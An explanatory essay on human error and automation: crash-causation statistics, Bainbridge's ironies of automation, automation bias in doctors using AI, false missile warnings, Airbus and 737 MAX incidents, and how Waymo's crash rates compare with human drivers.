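NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) also limited its sample to crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which at least one light passenger vehicle was damaged badly enough to need towing. Leaving out the early hours may have lowered the share of crashes attributed to drivers, since more people drive tired or drunk at night.

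Streetsblog USA (2020) complained that organisations, starting with the US Transportation Secretary, had kept citing human error as the cause of crashes despite the warning. In testimony supporting a bill in Maine, a resident cited the 94% and 2% figures and argued that no data suggested vehicle inspections make roads safer. The survey can't support that conclusion, because its researchers could easily have missed defects that a proper inspection finds. Inspections may also have kept the share of crashes attributed to vehicles low by removing some defects before they caused a crash.

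Nor does the figure mean that automated cars would prevent 94% of crashes. Recognition errors, such as inattention or failing to look properly, made up about 41% of the drivers' critical reasons. A car that always noticed hazards, but otherwise drove as people do, would remove the critical reason in about 39% of all crashes:

0.94 × 0.41 ≈ 0.39

Another third of the drivers' critical reasons were decision errors, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap. Whether an automated car avoids these errors depends on how its developers program or train it to drive. It could also crash in ways a human driver wouldn't.

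### Human error in aviation

The psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann gave a similar figure for aviation in a 2000 report for the Federal Aviation Administration, writing that human error had been implicated in 70% to 80% of civil and military accidents. People often change "implicated in" to "caused by", but an accident can involve both a pilot's error and a mechanical failure, so the figure doesn't mean that machines were responsible for only the remaining 20% to 30%.

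Shappell and Wiegmann warned that most accident reporting systems had no theory of human error behind them, so their databases were badly suited to analysing it. To improve this, they developed HFACS, a classification based on Reason's model, with four levels running from the unsafe act itself up to the organisation.

*Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* shows how much these shares can overlap. Researchers used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to study 37 medication incidents at a hospital. Decision errors and organisational processes each had an incidence of 48%, and the leading factors at the two levels in between had 37% and 40%. These four figures add up to more than 170%, so the same data could be used to blame about half of the problem on staff decisions or about half on the organisation.

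The share of accidents involving human error can also rise without people making more errors. Suppose pilot error causes 50 of 100 airline accidents and mechanical failure causes the other 50. If better engines prevent 40 of the mechanical accidents, pilot error will account for 50 of the remaining 60, and its share will rise from 50% to 83%. A high share may therefore partly reflect reliable machines, and it can't by itself show how often people err.

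### Errors judged in hindsight

Some safety researchers doubt that "human error" is a useful explanation. *Behind Human Error* (2010), by Sidney Dekker, David Woods, Richard Cook and two colleagues, argues that the label is often a judgement people make after they know how events turned out. Before an accident, workers have to choose between several reasonable actions with incomplete information. Investigators later know which information mattered and wonder how anyone could have missed it.

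At the chemical plant, a low pressure reading might have a dozen harmless explanations, and bleeding the pipe might be the right response nearly every time. After a spill, the same reading looks like an obvious sign of an open drain valve. If the valve had been closed, nobody would have called the technician's decision to bleed the pipe an error.

A 1991 experiment by Robert Caplan and colleagues supports this concern. Anaesthetists judged the care in a set of cases, each of which had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. They were less likely to rate the same care as appropriate when the injury was permanent.

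Attributing an accident to human error can also stop an investigation too early. During the Second World War, pilots of B-17 bombers sometimes pulled up the landing gear after touching down, when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were alike and close together, and giving them differently shaped knobs made the mistake much less likely. Only disciplining the pilots for what looked like carelessness would have left the next crew with the same confusing controls.

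Investigators can especially easily mistake a violation for the cause of an accident. Suppose the technicians skip the valve check in 90% of restarts because the schedule leaves no time for it. Even if the check were useless, investigators would find that somebody had skipped it before about 90% of spills. They would need to compare spill rates for restarts with and without the check to learn whether it matters. They would also need to ask why managers had accepted a schedule that made the rule impossible to follow.

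Judging people by the standards of their time partly guards against hindsight bias. *Intravenous fluid prescribing errors in children* counted an action as an error only if it departed from accepted best practice at the time. The researchers compared the errors with newer national guidelines in a separate step. Some hindsight bias remains, because people mostly report incidents after something has gone wrong.

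Much of the field has moved toward the critics' view. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* concludes that research on individual error has been useful but that the focus must now move to the failure of whole systems. *Errors and Action Monitoring* draws a similar conclusion from brain research. The brain has several mechanisms for handling its own errors, which suggests that errors are a normal part of how it works, so designers should build systems that tolerate them.

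A weakness of the critique is that designers and managers also work with limited time and information. If circumstances excuse the technician's error, they may excuse her manager's too. A practical place to stop tracing causes is at something that somebody can change, whether that is the design of a valve or how a person does the job.

### Differences between people

Some people perform better than others in the same situation. In the harder steam-generator scenario at Halden, crews took an average of 5 minutes 50 seconds to reduce the reactor's pressure, but the fastest took 2 minutes 22 seconds and the slowest more than 16 minutes. The slowest crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a minor pump problem and was the only one to exceed the time limit.

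In the scenario with false water-level readings, one operator stayed focused on the crew's main goal, watched the levels closely and identified the faulty readings. His crew started emergency cooling in time. The NRC study calls this the only "real" success. In another crew, a meeting that never ended kept people from reaching the right procedure.

These cases suggest that attention and teamwork matter, and instructors can teach both. Training also gives people practice with situations they would otherwise meet for the first time in an emergency. In HEART, unfamiliarity with a situation is the largest factor and can make an error about 17 times as likely. Rest matters too, since tired drivers in NHTSA's crash survey were twice as likely as others to make errors in controlling the car.

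This evidence is a weaker case for selecting better people than it looks. Each crew attempted each scenario only once, so a good result could have been luck. To show that some crews are consistently better, researchers would have to test the same crews many times. The observers who rated teamwork also knew which crews had done badly, so hindsight could have affected their ratings. It could also have affected NHTSA's researchers, who judged after each crash whether the driver had been tired.

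Reason recommended the substitution test as a simple way to decide between changing the system and training the person. Investigators ask whether another person with similar qualifications would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. Half the Halden crews failed to deal with the leaking generator, so the missing radiation readings were the obvious place to start. Only one crew in 14 ran out of time because of a meeting, so in that case it made more sense to look at how the crew worked together. At the chemical plant, managers could watch several other technicians restart the pump and count how many reach for the wrong valve.

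## People supervising automated systems

If a computer takes over the pump restart at the chemical plant, the technician can no longer turn the wrong valve. Instead she has to watch the computer and step in if something goes wrong. This can be harder to do well than restarting the pump herself, even though it looks easier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, for process plants and aircraft cockpits.

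### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only what they understand well enough to specify, so the operator keeps the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to watch for problems and take over when the automatic system can't handle a situation.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, and automation removes that practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something is already wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their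 operators had gained from manual control, which later generations would not have.

The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, which psychologists call loss of vigilance. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

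Automatic control can hide a fault. If a drain valve at a plant leaked slowly, a controller might keep opening the inlet wider to hold the pressure steady. The gauge would look normal until the inlet was fully open. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Simulators can provide some of this training, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also have to practise general strategies.

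Bainbridge's paper explains how supervision fails, but it gives no error rates and does not imply that automation makes a system less safe overall. In experiments the paper cites, people did better with manual control when there was a single process to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### Doctors and wrong advice from AI

An attentive supervisor can still fail by trusting the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

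*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

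| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared how readers did with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have done with none. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often, which could make the danger look greater than it is in practice. But frequent errors should also have made the readers suspicious, so rarer errors might fool them more easily.

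Language models can have the same effect. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so teaching people about the problem may not be enough to prevent it.

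*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice reportedly made them ten times as likely to decide accurately. That figure probably refers to odds, since anyone who was right more than 10% of the time unaided couldn't be right ten times as often. If unaided accuracy were 50%, ten times the odds would raise it to 91%. The same review reports that people rely on AI more when its answers are harder to check, and that the AI's explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

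Training in the subject itself may offer more protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more advanced radiology training was strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The study included only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much weaker.

Outside simulations, the evidence is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. However, the comparison covers all the notes together, so a few doctors following a few wrong suggestions would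 hardly change the result.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without AI, 795 before its introduction and 648 afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

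Bainbridge's argument predicts this drop, but the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of it. The comparison covered only a few months on each side, which seems quick for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's prompts and looked less carefully when it was off. If so, a reminder might restore their performance faster than retraining would.

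### False missile warnings

People have also caught serious machine faults. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off while officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. None of the stations had detected any missiles, and the officers dismissed the warning after about six minutes.

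On 3 June 1980, displays at US Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then about 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, command posts had different counts, and the satellites and radars detected no missiles.

A failed 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and the messages had no adequate check to detect the change. A basic checksum could have stopped the false alarm before anyone had to judge whether it was real.

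On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one US missile launch and then four more. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches, so he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov's first reason was a guess about American strategy. He later said he had been far from certain, and much of the story depends on his own account. The American officers had better evidence because they could check sensors that the faulty equipment did not affect. In each case, people needed a second source of information and a few minutes to consult it, but they did not have to be more reliable than the computer at detecting missiles.

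### Two Airbus aircraft

The pilots of Qantas Flight 72 had to deal with a fault that was already moving the aircraft. The bad data set off stall and overspeed warnings, which made little sense together because one means the wing is close to losing lift and the other means the aircraft is flying too fast. When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A second, smaller dive followed within three minutes. The crew never identified the fault in flight. They flew by hand, compared their instruments, diverted to the nearest suitable airport and landed safely. Their skill probably kept the accident from getting worse, but the first dive was too sudden for them to prevent the injuries.

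Accounts differ on whether radiation was involved. Unlike SIDC, AirlineRatings' *How did 6000 Airbus aircraft end up grounded?* describes a bit flip as the most likely remaining explanation. The Australian final report, more cautious than either, did not establish what triggered the air-data unit's fault and found too little evidence to say whether a particle did.

In the JetBlue incident, the autopilot, not the crew, corrected the dive. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes the airline's maintenance report, which identifies the second of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers as the cause. Mechanics replaced it, and the system passed its tests. According to BEA, the dive probably happened during a switchover between these computers.

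People contributed mainly on the ground, where Airbus used the event to find a weakness in software already installed on thousands of aircraft. On 28 November, regulators ordered airlines to replace the affected computers or return them to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight. The only exception allowed an aircraft up to three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where engineers could do the work.

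Engineers had to board each aircraft, and an update took two to three hours, according to AirlineRatings. By 1 December, fewer than 100 were still grounded.

Investigators have not publicly established that radiation caused the dive. ATC News' *Airbus update on A320 Family precautionary fleet action* (2025) reprints an Airbus statement that analysis of the event revealed that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". That wording describes a vulnerability but doesn't say that it caused the dive. The NTSB text on NTSB Reports doesn't mention radiation, but says Airbus identified the design of the computer's software as "a possible contributing factor". NTSB investigators attended Thales's examination of the computers in France, but the text gives no results.

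The solar storm of 11 November was a rough test of the radiation explanation. According to SIDC, radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level, and airlines did not yet know they had to remove the software. The published accounts mention no second dive that day. Radiation may still have caused the first dive, but this suggests that a particle would have to hit a very specific place, perhaps at a specific moment such as a switchover.

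### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots to contain a fault, but two crews could not. Their crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, according to *Software-Problem verzögert Zulassung neuer Boeing-Variante*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The report identifies the main trigger as an assistance program that sometimes intervened too strongly. During certification, Boeing employees had told US authorities that pilots didn't need special training for the program.

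The program, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when the angle between the wing and the airflow seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, the sensor in use gave a false high reading. If the pilots corrected the tail with their electric switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

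Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the unwanted tail movement and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement without simulating the other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the crews also had a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, and had to work out which problem to deal with first.

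The second crew flew after Boeing had told airlines how to respond. They turned off power to the tail's electric motor, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand, so they had no practical way to complete the procedure.

Boeing could have made the pilots' job much easier by designing MCAS to compare the two sensors and turn off if they disagreed. The revised software does this. It also activates only once for each high reading and can't move the tail too far for pilots to counter with the control column.

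### Recoveries missing from accident records

The night before the first crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they used cutoff switches to turn off power to the tail's electric motor and landed safely. Their report mentioned the erroneous speed and altitude readings but not the stall warning or the cutoff switches. Mechanics did some work on the aircraft and returned it to service. It crashed the next morning, killing 189 people, and the earlier crew's success probably became widely known only because of that crash.

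Accident records leave out most cases in which people recover from a malfunction. Suppose crews deal with 10,000 dangerous malfunctions and handle all but ten, which end in accidents. Investigators might find some crew error in each of the ten. Their records would then show crews failing every time, although crews had handled 99.9% of the malfunctions.

In Line Operations Safety Audits, airlines put trained observers in the cockpit to see what crews do on ordinary flights. Merritt and Klinect's *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006) reported that crews made at least one error on about 80% of more than 4,500 observed flights. Roughly a quarter of the errors led to another error or to an unsafe state, such as the wrong speed. The rest had no such effect, either because a pilot corrected the error or because it didn't matter.

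Crews also handle many equipment faults. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that pilots deal with a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook and colleagues at NASA applied that share to about 244 million flights over ten years:

244 million × 0.20 ≈ 49 million flights with a malfunction

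There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error contributed to 80% of them, that is about 310 accidents, or one for roughly every 157,000 flights on which pilots managed a malfunction.

Most malfunctions are minor, and many of these aircraft would have landed safely whatever the crew did. Pilots may also fly more carefully when an observer is sitting behind them. The figures show that people often manage faults, but they don't measure how many accidents people prevent.

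Machines make unrecorded recoveries too. Probably nobody outside the airline would have heard of the JetBlue autopilot's correction if the dive had injured no one, and redundant computers can outvote an error without the pilots noticing. A fair count would therefore need to include successful recoveries by both people and machines.

### When a human check helps

A supervisor can miss a machine's error or replace a correct result with a wrong one. The errors that remain are:

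remaining errors = machine errors × share missed + correct results × share wrongly overridden

Suppose a machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. Its supervisor catches 90% of the errors but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct results:

0.001 × 0.10 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.010

The supervisor and machine together are wrong about once in 100 decisions, ten times as often as the machine alone. When the machine is very reliable, it may therefore be better to let the supervisor pause a decision and look for more evidence than to let her override it immediately. The NORAD officers could do this, unlike the pilots of a diving aircraft.

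Evidence is most useful for checking a system if it doesn't pass through that system. Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the main displays in a control room directly to the instruments and use computer-generated displays only for detail. A radiologist can get some of the same benefit by recording a rating before seeing the AI's suggestion.

If a fault can do serious harm within seconds, people can't be the main protection. Bainbridge argued that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Even slower systems can make decisions faster than their supervisors can check them. She pointed out that a person can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them at a pace and by a method the person can follow, which may be less efficient. An AI agent could,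 for example, work at full speed on a copy of the data but wait for approval before changing the original.

The supervisor also needs the power to act. *FAA panel finds Boeing 737 Max software glitch poses no safety risk* (Versprille, 2026) describes a newer 737 MAX fault that can force the autopilot into a simpler mode after an aborted landing. The FAA accepted the risk "because pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and the indications are clear. The crews in the two 737 MAX crashes had neither full control nor clear indications. But the power to act doesn't help if nobody uses it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their cybersecurity test after the alert in June 2026, but decided they didn't need to.

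Practice is easy to neglect because it seems unnecessary when a system is reliable. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if manual control is too risky. Hospitals could also have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, although those patients would lose whatever benefit the AI provides.

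## Comparing machine and human failure rates

The case for giving a job to a machine often depends on the claim that the machine fails less often than a person does. A failure rate is simple in principle:

failure rate = number of failures / exposure

A count of failures means little without exposure, which is the number of miles, hours, tasks or decisions in which a failure could have happened. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) applies this to the crash reports that US regulators collect on automated cars. A company whose cars drive more miles, or on busier streets, can report more crashes even if its cars are safer. The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes also leaves out exposure, so it cannot be compared with a machine's crash rate.

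### Conditions for a fair comparison

Machine and human failure rates are comparable only if they cover similar tasks and use the same definition of failure. Suppose a technician at a chemical plant causes a spill in 3 of every 1,000 pump restarts, and a computer causes one in every 10,000. The technician's rate is 30 times as high, but if the computer returns difficult restarts to the technician, its record covers only the easy ones. The definitions may also differ. A sensor may log every drip, while people report only puddles and seldom record the errors they catch in time.

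The severity of the failures matters as well. If the technician's spills average 10 litres and the computer's average 1,000, the expected losses are:

technician: 0.003 × 10 = 0.03 litres per restart

computer: 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 litres per restart

The computer spills far less often but loses more than three times as much.

Evaluators also have to choose which people to compare the machine with. The average worker is the right baseline for predicting what would happen if machines replaced the present workforce. If a plant could instead hire experts or make sure its staff were rested, the machine should have to outperform experts or rested staff. Each baseline is reasonable as long as the evaluators state which one they used.

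### Waymo's crash record

Self-driving cars are the best-measured case. US companies have to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo's own research team wrote the latest peer-reviewed study of crash rates that the company cites. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The human benchmark came from police reports and mileage data for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same areas. The largest reduction was in injury crashes at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96% lower than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo.

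Waymo has since updated the figures on its website to June 2026, when its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. They had about 183 crashes in which anyone was injured. By Waymo's estimate, average human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, so the reduction is 82%. An earlier study of only 7.1 million miles found a reduction of 80%, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), so the result has been fairly stable. It varies a lot by type of crash:

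| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Usually another driver fails to stop behind the Waymo car, and the car's software can do little to prevent the collision.

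The 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or a death is based on very few events. Waymo's rates for each city imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected. If three is the observed number, the true average could plausibly be between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction could be between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end.

### An independent check

A company has an interest in how its own safety figures turn out. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It had not been peer reviewed when IIHS released it in July 2026. IIHS is not part of Waymo, though Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

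The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Companies had to report any physical contact, however slight, while people often don't call the police even after a real collision. The three researchers therefore read the description of every incident reported from July 2021 to December 2024 and considered whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

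A comparison of machine and human failure rates can depend on which incidents are counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same areas, so comparing the two figures directly would make Waymo's rate look 83% higher. The researchers judged that only 64 of the 372 incidents were possibly worth reporting. Counting only those gives Waymo a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

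Those 64 include 39 doubtful cases. Counting only the clear ones would make the reduction 88%. But the judgements could also have been too lenient. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the incidents that the researchers considered too minor to report. The categories add up to about 180 incidents involving police, while the researchers classed only 159 as possibly reportable, though officers may take more interest in a driverless car than in an ordinary one. Even if Waymo's count were raised by 13% to correct for lenient judgements, its crash rate would still be 64% lower than the human one.

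Nobody outside Waymo appears to have checked the mileage, but the company would need to have overstated it about threefold for its true crash rate to match that of human drivers.

The results apply only to Waymo. Its former competitor Cruise had 41 possibly reportable crashes in driverless operation, but companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, a method that needs no mileage data but can't show which cars crash more often.

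### How the human benchmark changes the result

Waymo used a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, while IIHS used 1.27. Their Phoenix benchmarks were much closer, at 1.95 and 1.33.

The Phoenix gap is almost exactly the size of Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. The company assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the police figure by 0.68:

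1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 1.96

The same correction would raise IIHS's San Francisco figure only to 1.87. The rest of the gap probably comes from location. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's adjustment makes sense because crowded districts have more crashes per mile, but with the benchmark of 1.87, its injury reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%.

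The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%.

Mismatched units can also distort the comparison. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles. Waymo's figures count its own crashed vehicles, so comparing them with that baseline would make Waymo look worse than it is.

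### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars have driven mostly in cities without snow. The studies also left out freeways for both Waymo and human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither study could adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. This could make Waymo look worse by comparison if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

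A company can also withdraw its cars from conditions they don't handle well. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix problems around construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a newspaper report. That is sensible, but it means the safety record covers the conditions the company chose.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics attribute Waymo's advantage mostly to modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking, since the human fleet includes many old cars. The insurer Swiss Re tested this with Waymo in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 20% fewer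 injury claims than average, so vehicle age explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

Driverless cars often travel empty, which must lower their injury rate somewhat. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes had no occupants. But empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

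Waymo's software can contact a person for help in unusual situations, so the crash record reflects the software and people working together. It doesn't show how safe the software would be alone. Anyone planning to run such cars with less human help would need new evidence of their safety.

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so a crash rate for sober and attentive drivers isn't available. Suppose that impaired or distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have half the crashes. The rate for everyone else would be:

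4.06 × 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 2.3 crashes per million miles

Waymo's 1.28 would still be more than 40% lower, but a different guess could make the gap much smaller. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulations that depend on the company's assumptions about how people react.

Professional drivers would be another useful baseline. Impact NYC, which published a report on robotaxis in New York, claimed that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says this is wrong. The driverless miles in Waymo's published record all come from other cities, so the comparison mixes the effect of the driver with the effect of the streets.

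Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued that the question remains open and that there are better ways to prevent deaths regardless. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's rate of serious injuries is about a tenth that of human drivers. IIHS president David Harkey took a position between them, saying in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". The evidence supports Harkey for injuries in the cities studied, but does not support the same conclusion for deaths.

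### Why injury results don't settle the risk of death

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that its rate is lower. At the human rate, one would expect only 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and the chance of having none would be 33%.

A simple rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

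(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For Waymo's 50 million miles, the limit is 3 / 50 million, or 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is almost three times the human rate, so the record was consistent with Waymo's true fatal crash rate being either much lower or much higher than that of human drivers.

At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. If it had only one, that would be fairly strong evidence of a lower rate, because the chance of one or none at the human rate is 1.7%. Two would be weaker evidence, because the chance of two or fewer is 6%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it still has too few miles to test whether its rate of fatal crashes differs from the human rate.

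With so few events, the comparison also depends on which ones count. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed him, then drove off. A comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include this one, as it would if a human had been driving the Waymo car.

It's tempting to assume that deaths will fall in line with injuries. But suppose an automated car has 80% fewer fatal crashes of the ordinary kinds and also has a new fault that kills someone once in 40 million miles. Its total rate would be:

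0.2 × 2.2 + 2.5 ≈ 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles

The car would be about a third more deadly than human drivers despite a much better injury record. It would still have a 23% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars have such a fault, but the injury figures alone couldn't rule one out.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, worked out the mileage needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate they used was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, it would have to drive this far without causing a death:

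3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the US. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

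These calculations assume that the car stays the same. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software because each version alone has too few. That is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but an update can introduce a fault that could not have appeared in the earlier miles.

### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators expect much more of aircraft. A failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The reasoning behind this number is simple. In the past, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and shared the risk equally among them:

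(1 / 1,000,000) × 10% / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, and the aircraft as a whole may fail more often. The assumption of 100 types was arbitrary.

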